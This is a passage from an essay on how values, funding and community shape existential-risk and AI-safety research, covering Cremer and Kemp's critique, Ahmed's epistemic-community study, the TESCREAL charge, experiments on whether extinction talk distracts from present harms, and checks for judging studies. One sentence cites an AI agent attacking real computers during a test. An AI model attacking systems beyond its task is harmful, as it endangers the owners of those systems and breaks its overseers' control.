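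The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament only partly supports that expectation, since combining forecasts helped but the public did much worse than the experts. This is a reason to consult a wide range of forecasters, but not to have a citizens' assembly estimate the probability of an AI takeover. The case for asking citizens is much stronger for deciding which risks are worth taking, because expertise in computing or physics doesn't settle that question.

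These remedies depend on values too. Giving everyone an equal say is a moral principle, and so is the caution that Cremer and Kemp recommend. An assembly of living people leaves out future generations, whom longtermists would want represented. Cremer and Kemp's principles have far more public support than transhumanism does, but researchers who rely on them should still disclose that.

### Pressure over publishing

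Cremer said when the paper came out that the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. According to Cremer, some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending the field's main funders. Others thanked the pair privately but would not have dared to write the paper themselves.

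This is one side's account, and it names nobody. Cremer also said that the two did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied publicly that he was keen to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. But the fear of losing money can bias a field even if funders never punish anyone. If ten people consider writing a critical paper and eight decide it isn't worth the risk, readers see only two critics and may conclude that the argument is nearly settled.

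Researchers in the field have raised such questions themselves. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), published by the Cambridge centre, includes questions about how diverse the field is and what harm it might do, but does not answer them definitively.

### AI safety as a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how people come to share beliefs about AI risk, examining four sites where this happens. The university's centre for technology policy, CITP, describes their work as a study of an "epistemic community", meaning a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

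| Site | How it can reinforce shared beliefs |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Newcomers learn the community's arguments, and then find jobs where they act on them |
| Forecasting | Members' expectations become numbers, which journalists and officials can repeat |
| Research | Papers circulate on the same forums, among readers who already accept the basic argument |
| Prize competitions | Money draws outsiders to problems that the community has chosen |

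Each site strengthens the others. For example, a student might join a reading group on superintelligence, take advice from a forum, get a job at an AI company and then write papers that the next group of students reads.

There is some evidence that recruitment works this way. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey by a team that funds recruitment and training. Without prompting, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding as one of the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

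Such recruitment can make agreement among specialists look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause extinction, and 200 find it convincing. If half of those 200 join the field, along with 5% of the other 800, the field gains 100 believers and 40 doubters. In a survey of these specialists, 71% would say they believe the argument, although only 20% of the students who heard it were convinced. A survey of AI safety researchers therefore can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Many other fields also attract people who are already drawn to the subject, but volcanologists, for example, can check their beliefs against eruptions.

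People in AI safety do not all share the same views. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 specialists and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, although many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. Funding also does not fully determine which research gets attention. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis, found that interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

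The community's distance from universities probably matters more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own institutions, researchers escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Navaie takes Ahmed's study as a warning about relying on trust and reputation, and so proposes disclosure rules. Disclosure would help readers spot a shared assumption, but someone who doesn't share it would still need to examine it.

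### The charge of ideology

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, make a harsher charge. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL beliefs (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain common among people trying to build such AI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

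At least part of the bundle does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a leading eugenicist. This history is a good reason to look closely at whose lives a researcher counts as valuable, or which futures they call "desirable".

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It is a poor guide to people's policy views, because it covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. The origins of a belief also can't show whether it is true. When an AI agent attacks real computers during a test, the attack happened whatever the evaluator believes about the far future. Origins matter more when there is little evidence and a conclusion depends on trusting someone's judgement, as estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still do.

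### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A more common charge is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Nature* made this charge in the 2023 editorial that Price criticised. A House of Lords committee also said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and objects that fears of extinction reflect the priorities of rich countries. Its example is Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were doing harm before chatbots existed.

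This charge can be at least partly tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

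Reading headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% range from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, so any loss of concern was probably small. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Three or four of those tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so a single odd result is weak evidence.

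The experiments measured what people thought right after reading a few headlines. They can't show what years of coverage would do, or how governments and donors divide their money.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at politics and business instead. They split the charge into four claims: that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws for future systems. They found little support for any of them. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible, since cleaning biased data might do nothing to prevent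 an AI takeover.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so readers have reason to check this argument carefully. The argument has a gap. Swoboda and colleagues point out that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without competition from existential risk. For example, if spending on present harms rose from $10 million to $15 million but would have reached $20 million without that competition, $5 million went elsewhere. Nobody can observe what the spending would have been.

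Diversion of researchers and grants is more plausible, because one person can't do two full-time jobs. The field's name may contribute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that counting any work to reduce harm from AI as AI safety conflicts with how people in the field talk. Those people tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. A donor to "AI safety" may therefore fund little work on biased hiring software without having chosen to exclude it. On present evidence, talk of extinction has not made the public care less about today's harms, but its effect on funding and careers is unknown.

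### How much of the work needs longtermism

Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to condemn extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, one of the philosophers they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. So a researcher can study extinction without being a utilitarian. This defence doesn't cover permanent technological stagnation, which is a disaster only on some views of what humanity is for.

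Present-day lives alone can also justify much of the work, if it reduces the risk enough. For a hypothetical $1 billion programme that slightly lowers the chance that everyone dies, the table compares counting only the eight billion people alive now with counting the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, present people only | Cost per present life | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ |
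|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12.5 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $1.25 billion | 1 million |

The first programme is well worth its cost whether or not future people are counted. The second is borderline if only present people are counted, because US regulators usually value a life saved at a little over $10 million. The third is worth its cost only if people in the far future are counted. The second row matches Bostrom's own example, where his choice of whom to count multiplies the benefit by more than a million.

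Longtermist values therefore matter most when the effect of the work is tiny or very uncertain. Someone who thinks a programme would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 can justify it without those values, but has to defend that figure, which is usually the hardest part.

### Suspicion of nuclear research

Nuclear researchers have faced similar suspicion for much longer. RAND did its early work on nuclear strategy for the US Air Force, and the laboratories that design the weapons also study their effects. Cremer and Kemp argue that game theory and the foreign-policy thinking of the time helped justify greater secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. In their view, people who presented themselves as neutral analysts of a threat helped make the United States less democratic and not necessarily safer.

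Military funding may tempt researchers to play down the effects of the weapons, while a donor who worries about catastrophe may attract researchers who expect the worst. Both sides of the nuclear winter dispute had funding. The US government pays for Los Alamos, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for Xia and colleagues' famine study. This doesn't show which side is right about the effects of burning cities, but it meant that each could afford to challenge the other.

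Research on AI takeover has fewer well-funded sceptics. That may be changing, as *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Governments have biases too, including wanting their national AI companies to succeed, but these at least differ from the biases of the field's main donors.

The best evidence of funding bias would come from comparing results across funders. Medical researchers have done this for drugs and found that trials paid for by the manufacturer tend to produce more favourable results. Nobody can yet do the same for estimates of extinction risk from AI, because there are too few independent ones to compare.

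### What to check in a study

Readers can first check who funded the research and whether the funder could change or block the results. A grant from a donor worried about existential risk is a weaker reason for doubt if the researchers registered their methods in advance, or if the funder also published unfavourable reviews of the work, as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's report. Readers can also check whether the researchers hope to get their next grant from the same funder.

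A study should also state its premises, including what it treats as a catastrophe, whose lives it counts and whether it gives extra weight to the far future. If it uses "existential" without defining it, the reader can substitute "extinction" and see whether the argument still works.

The last check is to see whether changing the values changes the result. Xia and colleagues' estimate of how many people would go hungry after a nuclear war does not depend on what the reader thinks about future generations. In Carlsmith's 2021 calculation, only the last of the six steps is mainly a value judgement. He gives a 95% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Without that step, his estimate rises from 5.1% to 5.4%, so his moral views hardly affect the number. Shared beliefs could still have influenced the other five steps, such as the one about how hard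 it is to build safe systems. Checking those steps requires estimates from people who came to the subject in a different way.
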